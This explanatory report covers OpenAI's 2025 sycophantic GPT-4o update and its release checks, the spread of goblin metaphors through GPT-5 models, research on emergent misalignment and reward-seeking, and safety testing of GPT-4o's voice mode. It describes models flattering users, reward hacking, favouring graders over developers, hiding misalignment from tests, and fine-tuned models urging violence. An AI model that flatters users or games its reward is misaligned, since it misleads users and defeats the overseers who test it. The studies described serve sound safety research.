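The update merged several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the new signal had probably added to the effect, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

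An illustration with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores each answer by adding a main score, for qualities such as correctness, to a user-approval score multiplied by a weight *w*:

total reward = main score + *w* × approval score.

| Answer | Main score | Approval score | Total at *w* = 0.2 | Total at *w* = 0.4 | Total at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
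| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.14 |

The flattering answer scores higher overall when the weight *w* is above 0.4. The candid answer's main score is 0.2 higher in every column, but above that weight the flattering answer's lead in approval outweighs this difference.

Two changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. If engineers set *w* to 0.3 and change nothing else, the candid answer wins by 0.92 to 0.87. If they instead leave approval out and add training data that raises the flattering answer's main score from 0.6 to 0.7, the candid answer still wins, by 0.8 to 0.7. If they make both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.97 to 0.92, a problem that testing each change separately would not reveal.

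OpenAI also blamed user feedback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, which said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams investigating the update reached much the same conclusion. OpenAI did not report retraining the model with one change left out at a time, which would have shown how much each contributed. It could say only which changes had probably mattered, unlike CrowdStrike's engineers, who could identify the exact item that crashed Windows.

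The role of memory was especially uncertain, because OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later research makes such an effect more plausible. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on messages from invented users, with and without a profile of the user. They measured inappropriate agreement, or how often a model went along with a claim it should have corrected or challenged. Placing the user's profile directly before the message raised this rate by about seven percentage points. Placing a long analytical text there instead slightly lowered it, so the extra length did not cause the increase.

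### The checks before release

The April update did well on OpenAI's evaluations of mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. None of the evaluations used for launch decisions measured sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made this research part of the release process.

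Flattery is hard to specify but possible to test for. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) used several published tests. In one, the model assesses the same work several times, while the user claims to like it, to dislike it, to have written it or not to have written it. If the assessment improves when the user claims to be the author, the model is flattering them, and nobody needs to decide how good the work is. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Around the time of the rollback, the developer Tim Duffy released another, syco-bench.

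OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. They also covered high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. A request for an opinion on a business plan fits neither category. The company also had some tests for false statements and deception, but used them mainly to track progress over time.

The experienced staff who talked to the model came closest to finding the fault. OpenAI says that they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some said the model "felt" slightly off and some worried more about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and three employees told the reporters that it had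 set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but they give different impressions of how much the company knew.

The last check was an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. Four employees told the reporters that test users preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily.

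These results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of rating in the A/B test to judge whether it had improved. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both the training and the test. CrowdStrike's tests had a similar flaw, since they used the same wildcard as the detection patterns already in use.

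OpenAI then had to decide whether some testers' unease justified holding back an update with good scores. It released the update and later said this was the wrong call. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that OpenAI's process produced something like hundreds of signals for each release. It adds that odd models are common during development and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with one. A vague impression would have been easy to dismiss in these conditions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had also become an important measure at OpenAI by then.

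### Whether people prefer flattering answers

OpenAI's explanation depends on users rewarding flattery, at least sometimes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that people do reward it, even when it impairs their judgement. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot made either sycophantic or more critical. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title reports that they also rated the quality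 of its answers 9% higher.

People also tend to choose a sycophantic chatbot after trying others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it often said it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it had given the most useful advice.

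Other experiments found no demand for additional flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 participants make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to another person. Participants first stated which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, and others with one instructed to be more sycophantic. The more sycophantic chatbot supported the participant's leaning in 77% of the considerations it raised, compared with 62% for the ordinary chatbot. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable.

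The effect on decisions was also milder than many researchers feared. The ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, probably because even its slanted advice contained useful information. Extra sycophancy weakened this convergence but left people no further apart than they were without a chatbot. Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected AI advice to push such people further apart.

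Naveed and Fain help reconcile these results. They gave four versions of one model different instructions and had about 400 people each use one version to discuss policy questions or improve an email. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first still answered correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions higher than the ordinary one.

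Users thus seem to penalise a chatbot for being more candid than usual, but not to reward it for flattering them more than usual. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues fit this pattern, because their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. This pattern makes OpenAI's A/B test harder to interpret. GPT-4o was already sycophantic before the April update, so the extra flattery may not have been what test users liked. The update also changed the model's memory and data, and OpenAI had picked the candidates for the test partly because they scored well on intelligence. Because OpenAI tested the merged update, the results could not show which of these factors users liked.

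The data that developers train on also favours agreement, but only slightly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections in which people had chosen between answers. The share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common outcome in all three. Much of the preference was for agreement with users who were right.

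The collections differed sharply when a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Annotators whom another project recruited from five countries to represent diverse values leaned against it by 2.3 points. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings probably resemble the Arena votes more closely, since both come from people judging answers to their own questions.

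Developers often train a second model to turn choices like these into a single reward score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes this procedure. If most of the agreeable answers in the data were also correct, the score can reward agreement in general. Automated scoring can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose scoring rules emphasised qualities such as supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the rules played down those qualities.

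### What OpenAI changed afterwards

On 2 May OpenAI promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process and to give more weight to the judgement of expert testers. It said it would block a release over problems with personality, reliability or deception even if A/B tests looked good. In some cases, volunteers would try a new version before its release. The company also said it would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

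OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports the first sycophancy results; the April tests had not measured sycophancy. The company had scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, so that flattery counted directly against an answer. On a fixed set of messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, the main model gave sycophantic answers less often than GPT-4o did, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

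*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, welcomes the improvement but warns that such training may eventually produce flattery that users do not notice. The test results cannot rule this out, because if the tests and the training use similar scoring, a model could improve on both while flattering people in ways that neither detects.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to make ChatGPT too critical. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Daily use was one of the measures on which the April update had done well.

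OpenAI's later safety reports put more emphasis on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for it in October 2025. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), which cover later default models in ChatGPT, both report results for emotional reliance but have no section on sycophancy. The two problems only partly overlap, because a chatbot can praise a hopeless business plan without making anyone depend on it. Readers therefore cannot tell from these two reports whether ChatGPT has become more or less flattering since GPT-5.

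Tests before release have become more realistic in other respects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company removed identifying details from recent ChatGPT conversations and had the new model write a new final reply to each. It then automatically labelled the replies for deception and banned content. A developer could also use this method to test for flattery in ordinary conversations, without depending on whether users liked the answers.

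The August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 tested OpenAI's promise to block releases. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable answers fell from 96.7% with the previous default model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI released the model anyway. It reported no increase in undesirable answers on the subject in trials with real users, and said it would investigate why the results differed. Unlike in April 2025, the company checked these trials for bad answers and not just for signs of approval, and it published the decline on the day of release. But it again went ahead when favourable results from live use conflicted with a warning from another check.

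A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI had also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it widely. It adopted them mainly because of Astra's ability to break into computer systems.

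## Goblin metaphors in the GPT-5 models, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, but a smaller fault lasted through several versions of its models. From GPT-5.1 in November 2025 onwards, the models used more and more metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures, each harmless on its own. OpenAI eventually traced the metaphors to training for one optional personality, a personality used in one in forty of ChatGPT's responses. By then, the metaphors had spread to users who had never chosen it.

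### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign of the goblin habit to November 2025, just after the launch of GPT-5.1, and says the habit may have begun earlier. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. No test score had dropped, and nothing pointed to a specific change in training.

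Staff and users noticed an even larger rise in goblin metaphors with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found the cause. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5, released in April, never had the personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

Many people learned of the habit from OpenAI's attempt to suppress it. The company had posted the system prompt for its coding agent, Codex, on GitHub. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that readers found an instruction in the prompt never to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April.

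### How OpenAI found the cause

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the options was "Nerdy". Its system prompt asked for a playful mentor who would enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the ratio between their rates:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

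On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as any other response.

This does not prove that the model had a tic, because people who want a nerdy chatbot may also ask more questions about fantasy games, where mentioning goblins is appropriate. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the text needs to communicate, so frequency alone is not enough to identify one. For example, most of the mentions of frogs that OpenAI found in its own search were legitimate.

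OpenAI next looked at answers from reinforcement learning (RL), the part of post-training that uses reward signals. Staff used Codex to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

That percentage counts datasets, however small the difference in each, so it does not measure how much extra reward mentions of creatures received. The comparison also cannot fully separate the effect of the word from the effect of the style around it, since an answer with a goblin may be more playful in other ways. OpenAI does not explain why mentions of creatures received more reward than other kinds of playful language.

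### How the habit spread

Programmers often put an optional feature behind a feature flag, a setting that controls whether the program runs the feature's code. Suppose the web shop offers playful order confirmations to customers who tick a box. The program runs the playful code only for those customers, and turning the flag off restores the usual message for everyone. Playful text can still reach other customers, for example if the code writes it into a database that the rest of the shop uses. An engineer can then look for the line of code that wrote it.

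Nerdy's system prompt worked much like a feature flag, because ChatGPT used it only for people who had chosen that personality. OpenAI also applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but training with it changed the weights that produce answers for all users.

To find out whether the habit had spread this way, OpenAI tracked creature words during training in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. Their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both. This is compatible with the 78-fold difference between users. For example, if "goblin" has a 1% chance of being the next word with the Nerdy prompt and a 0.01% chance without it, and training adds 1.1 to the word's score in both cases, its odds triple at a temperature of 1. The chances become about 2.9% and 0.03%, so the word is still nearly a hundred times as likely with the prompt.

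OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. The parallel growth supports this, but some other part of the training could have raised both rates. A second run without the Nerdy reward would have been a stronger test, but OpenAI does not report one.

The habit could also pass from one version to the next, because some of the example answers used in post-training come from existing models. If a reward favours playful answers and some of these mention goblins, the model learns to mention goblins more often during reinforcement learning. Some of its answers then become examples, and the model trained on them is more likely to mention goblins from the start. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

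It is unclear how much these examples contributed to GPT-5.5's habit. GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected the model directly.

### The remedies

Retiring the Nerdy personality reduced creature words in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering. The published shares suggest that total goblin mentions would have fallen by about two thirds if all Nerdy responses had contained goblins at the ordinary rate. The remaining third came from responses without the Nerdy prompt, and retiring the personality did not change the model's weights.

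OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered examples containing creature words out of its training data. These measures address the cause, but they can only help models trained afterwards. Filtering requires a list of words, and OpenAI discovered the raccoons and pigeons only after investigating further. A filter for "frog" would mostly have removed legitimate uses.

A habit can also appear in drawings. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something closer to a goblin. This was a single drawing, and it may have been a poor attempt at a unicorn rather than an example of the habit.

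These measures came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added the instruction to Codex as a workaround. It also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the goblin metaphors back.

An instruction may only partly suppress a trained habit. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to accept harmful requests, which it then did 100% of the time. When they added a system prompt telling it to refuse, it still accepted 26.2% of the requests. The original model accepted none, with or without that prompt.

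### Training the habit on purpose

Zhao and colleagues also reproduced the goblin habit, to find out when a behaviour appears only under the prompt used in training. They had a language model answer a wide range of questions, using the word "Goblin" in every answer, and fine-tuned other models on the answers. They repeated the fine-tuning with 15 different system prompts and tested each model under the other prompts as well. They did the same for three other behaviours, including sycophancy, and used two small open models, which produced 120 fine-tuned models in total.

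The researchers measured how narrow each habit was by subtracting its average rate under the other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. For example, a model that mentions goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt and 30% under the others has a narrowness of 60 percentage points. Training under "You are a helpful assistant" spread the habit of mentioning goblins widely to other prompts, while training under some more distinctive prompts kept it mostly to the training prompt.

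They propose that this happens because a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, which influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt that brings out a persona close to the default would then change behaviour under all prompts. To test this, they ran 10,000 web texts through each model under each prompt and compared its average activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The further a prompt was from the default, the narrower the habit tended to be. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

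They also replaced some of the trained models' activations with those of the untrained model. Where the goblin habit was narrow, replacing activations at the system prompt greatly reduced it. This had little effect on the model trained as a helpful assistant, but replacing activations at the marker that opens the assistant's reply did reduce the habit. That marker is the same under every prompt.

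The OpenAI models' habit of using goblin metaphors would probably count as narrow by their measure, since it was much more common under the Nerdy prompt. But many people can still encounter a habit that is rare outside its training prompt when the other prompts account for 97.5% of responses.

Earlier training can make later habits spread further. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues first used ordinary web text to train a model to respond under a playful prompt as it would by default, then trained new behaviours under that prompt. The narrowness of sycophancy fell from 26.0 points to 5.6, and that of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task) fell from 18.5 to about zero. The narrowness of goblins fell less, from 61.9 to 51.3. Commercial models go through many stages of training, so how far a habit spreads may depend on unrelated stages.

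The same researchers tried to contain the spread with a penalty for changing how the model responds under a reference persona. This is similar to the penalties that discourage a new model from departing from an old model's correct answers. In an RL experiment, the penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. OpenAI's models are far larger, and it is not known whether the penalty would work as well on them.

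### Emergent misalignment

The goblin metaphors spread to new conversations, but the behaviour itself stayed the same. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can also produce harmful behaviours that were not in the training data, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, then asked it about other subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money and advocated wiping out humanity.

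As controls, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned some models on secure code and others on insecure code presented as educational material, for instance for a security course. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither control produced the effect, which was strongest in GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports more cautiously that the educational version made the broad misalignment largely disappear. The effect therefore depended on the purpose that the examples implied, and neither fine-tuning on code nor the insecure code itself was enough to cause it.

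Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment in many models by training them on incorrect advice, reward hacking on harmless tasks and even unusual aesthetic preferences. Its extent is harder to establish because some studies use fewer than ten questions, and the reported rate can change substantially when a different AI judge scores the same answers.

To address these problems, Domingues and colleagues built a larger test with 3,202 items on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They left out test items on the same subject as the training, because a model trained on insecure code has not generalised very far if it then writes malware. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no effect. Models with nearly the same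 overall rate of misalignment often differed in which behaviours had become worse. The researchers trained each combination only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Researchers disagree about why the effect occurs. Some think that the training strengthens a bad persona already present in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides evidence for this. It reports that four unrelated kinds of bad training data shared a set of directions in the model's activations. Blocking these directions in the activations during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas blocking them in the weight updates reduced it only to 26.6%. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Other explanations emphasise the intent that the data imply or the training process itself. Domingues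 and colleagues point out that each explanation rests on different models and data, so nobody has yet been able to test them against one another.

The goblin case resembles these experiments in that training in a narrow setting changed behaviour in settings the developers had not meant to affect. It is much weaker evidence of danger, because the reward encouraged a playful style and OpenAI does not link it to any harmful behaviour in its account. Betley and colleagues trained their model on harmful examples, which most developers would try to keep out of their data.

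A developer could also detect the goblin metaphors more easily than emergent misalignment. A text search finds goblins, but a search for insecure code would not have found advice about electrocution. Domingues and colleagues note that some attempts to remove emergent misalignment have only hidden it, so that a model passes standard tests but misbehaves in particular contexts. A test that samples ordinary conversations could miss such a context, especially if it is as uncommon as the Nerdy personality was.

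### Forecasting which habits will grow

If developers could predict such changes, they could correct the training before release. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The fine-tuning affected answers to some questions more than others, so these predictions could help developers decide where to look for problems.

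For RL, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adapts an equation from population genetics. If a behaviour appears in a share *p* of answers, its log-odds are *L* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). In simplified form, the equation is

d*L*/d*t* = *kg*,

where *t* is training time, *g* is how much more reward the behaviour earns than its alternatives, and *k* is a constant for the training method. Beam's developers estimated the constant from a single run and compared their predictions with the results of 318 runs.

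The equation shows why a rare behaviour can escape attention for a long time. Suppose a behaviour appears in one answer in 1,000 and its log-odds rise by 1 every 100 steps. After 300 steps it appears in about 2% of answers, and after 700 steps in 52%. But a developer can forecast this growth only if someone has thought to measure the behaviour, and OpenAI began counting mentions of goblins only after a researcher had noticed them.

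*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by Apollo Research on 3 December 2026, takes a more general approach. Van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model tries to produce whatever its grader will score highly. A simpler model of training in the forum post *Physics of RL* similarly predicts that sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant, even if it is very rare at first.

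More varied training would not reinforce goblin metaphors the way it would reinforce reward-seeking, which can raise a model's score on almost any graded task. The metaphors earned extra reward under the Nerdy prompt, but they would not help a model solve equations or fix programs.

Apollo and OpenAI tested for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader would reward. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. The o3 result may therefore depend on the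 model or on how its developers trained it.

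## Adding audio: GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024

An update can give a model a new kind of input or output. In 2024 OpenAI added a voice mode to GPT-4o in which the model processed sound directly. Testers found failures that don't occur in text chat, such as the model replying in the user's own voice. But GPT-4o's training to refuse harmful requests worked about as well in speech as in text.

### From three models to one

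Before GPT-4o, people talked to ChatGPT through a chain of three models. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) explains that one model transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply to the transcript, and a third model read the reply aloud. The middle model received and produced only text, so it had no information about the user's tone, background noise or whether several people were speaking, and it could not laugh or sing. A reply took 2.8 seconds on average with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4.

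This chain was slow but fairly easy to test. The text model received written words whether the user typed or spoke, so tests with typed requests also covered spoken ones, except for transcription errors.

GPT-4o handles text, images and sound in a single neural network, which OpenAI trained end-to-end on all three. It replies to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person. Because the network receives the sound itself, two recordings of the same sentence can lead to different answers if they differ in tone, accent or background noise.

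On 13 May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, at first with only text and image inputs and text outputs. It said the other modalities needed more work on infrastructure, usability and safety, and it planned to offer the new voice mode first to some paying subscribers. When OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) appeared on 8 August, this Advanced Voice Mode was still in a limited trial.

### What the testers found

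More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, looked for failures in GPT-4o in four phases between early March and late June 2024. In the first phase, ten people had single exchanges with an early version. Thirty people then tried a version with some safety measures, and 65 took part in each of the last two phases. The final phase was the first in which testers used the iPhone app and talked to the model in real time, as customers would. OpenAI turned some of the testers' findings into tests it could repeat and score.

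In rare cases, GPT-4o imitated the user's voice without being asked. In one recording, it exclaims "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the tester's. The web version of OpenAI's system card links some of these cases to short, often inaudible messages, which can occur when a user coughs or talks to the phone while driving.

GPT-4o's ability to imitate voices is hard to remove because voice mode depends on it. The system message contains a sample of the voice GPT-4o should use, and OpenAI post-trains the model to answer in that voice. The user's speech is also a voice sample, so a model that can copy the voice in the system message can probably copy the user's too. OpenAI therefore added a classifier, a separate program that checks the voice while the model is speaking and stops the output if it doesn't match the chosen voice.

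In OpenAI's tests, the classifier had a recall of 1.0, meaning it caught every wrong voice. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about one in 25 of its alarms in English was false. Precision also depends on how common the failure is. If half of the test conversations contained a wrong voice, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier also stopped about 4.2% of normal conversations. At that rate, among 100,000 real conversations, of which 100 contained a wrong voice, it would stop those 100 and about 4,160 normal ones. OpenAI does not give the proportion in its test, so the real number of false alarms may be very different. It acknowledges that the safeguard may end conversations unnecessarily when people speak languages other than English.

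GPT-4o could also be used to identify people by their voices. OpenAI trained it to refuse such requests but still name the source of famous quotations. For example, the model should name Abraham Lincoln when a stranger recites "four score and seven years ago", but it should not name a celebrity who says an ordinary sentence. The released version correctly refused 98% of the time, up from 83% in an early version, and correctly answered questions about quotations 83% of the time, up from 70%.

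Users may also ask the model to judge a speaker. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to refuse to guess traits that sound alone cannot establish, such as intelligence or religion, and to answer cautiously about traits that sound may indicate, such as an accent. The share of correct responses rose from 60% in an unfinished version of the model to 84% in the finished one. The improvements in identifying speakers were also measured against an unfinished version. Both results show that post-training can teach a model rules for a new modality once somebody has noticed the problem.

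OpenAI had less evidence about the effects of poor audio. It reports anecdotes in which the model's safety behaviour became less reliable when recordings were low quality, when there was background noise or an echo, and when somebody interrupted the model. It gives no failure rates and says that remedies were at an early stage or still in development.

Some existing safeguards also worked only on words. OpenAI transcribed spoken requests and checked the text for erotic or violent language, but according to a footnote in the version of the card on OpenAI's website, this measure was not designed for sounds such as screams or gunshots. The company built separate filters to detect music, and during the limited trial it instructed the model not to sing.

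### Text tests converted to speech

OpenAI already had many safety tests for text. To reuse them, it turned the written prompts into speech with a program called Voice Engine, gave the recordings to GPT-4o, and scored the text of the replies. The words were the same in both versions, so any difference in the scores should reflect the switch from text to speech.

GPT-4o's text and audio scores differed by at most two percentage points in both sets of figures OpenAI published. In the main table of the GPT-4o system card's PDF version, 95% of answers were safe in text and 93% in audio. The model avoided refusing harmless requests 81% of the time in text and 82% in audio. The PDF's appendix and OpenAI's web version instead list safe answers at 99% in text and 100% in audio, and OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy.

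The appendix also contains a regression test that compares the new voice-mode model's text answers to typed prompts with those of the GPT-4o version then in use. Both models gave safe answers 99% of the time. The score for not refusing harmless requests fell from 91% to 89%, and the score for safe answers about non-violent illegal activity fell from 99% to 97%. Scores for other kinds of harmful content stayed the same or rose.

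These results count against the claim that a new modality always undoes safety training. A possible explanation comes from *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025), which studied other speech models. It found that the difference in performance between spoken and written input was related to how similarly a model represented the two internally, and that making the representations more similar could make answers to speech more accurate. If GPT-4o represents a spoken request much like its written equivalent, training it to refuse one should also affect how it responds to the other. This is only a hypothesis, because the paper measured performance rather than refusals.

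Synthetic speech lacks much of what distinguishes real speech from text. OpenAI notes that equations and code convert badly to speech, and that its recordings may not represent users' intonation, background noise or several people talking at once. The company tested 27 English voices from a wide range of countries and found no difference in safety behaviour between them. But these tests could not measure how often noise and interruptions caused the failures testers had reported.

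### The same requests on newer models

Outside researchers have since compared text and speech on other models, with less consistent results. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) tested models on written instructions and on speech in six emotions. Most models were less safe when given speech. Their behaviour also varied with the speaker's emotion, but the emotion that caused the most unsafe answers differed between models.

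In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found almost no such loss in refusals. They tested eight variants of models that accept speech, in English and Chinese. They presented each request as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied speakers and background sounds. Another AI model judged the replies, and its judgements on a sample agreed substantially with those of three people.

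The researchers tested both openly harmful requests and the handling of secrets. In the secrets tests, a user supplied a password, card number or similar credential and asked the model to repeat, format, check or save it. The table gives the results for five models with clean English speech.

| Model | Harmful requests refused: text | Harmful requests refused: speech | Credentials disclosed: text | Credentials disclosed: speech |
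|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 55.1% | 62.2% |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% | 81.1% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 69.9% | 62.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 66.8% | 88.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 19.4% | 81.1% |

The refusal rate for harmful requests changed by at most one percentage point in the first three models and rose in the two Gemini models. GPT-4o's audio version, which could not be tested on text, refused 97.0% of the spoken requests. Better training in newer models may explain the difference from the 2025 results, but the two groups also used different requests.

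Gemini-3-Pro protected most credentials in text but disclosed most of them in speech, even though it refused more harmful requests in speech. The three open models show no consistent pattern. Repeating a number that the user has just supplied arguably does little harm, but a provider that checked only whether refusals carried over could miss a large change in another safeguard.

### Requests that are risky only because of the sound

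Safety training on text is less helpful when the right answer depends on something the words do not contain. Wang and colleagues wrote requests that would be harmless from an adult in a quiet room, then changed only the audio. In one recording, a child asks how to use a power drill. The researchers wanted the model to mention that the speaker was a child and either add a warning or suggest asking an adult. They told every model beforehand that the speaker's voice and the background might matter.

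GPT-4o's audio version answered every child as if an adult had asked. To find out why, the researchers asked the models whether each voice belonged to a child or an adult. GPT-4o was right only 57.5% of the time, so it may often have failed to recognise the child. By contrast, it usually detected slurred speech when asked (92.8%) but rarely took it into account in its answers (2.7%). Qwen3-Omni recognised 90.0% of the children's voices but responded appropriately to only 0.5%.

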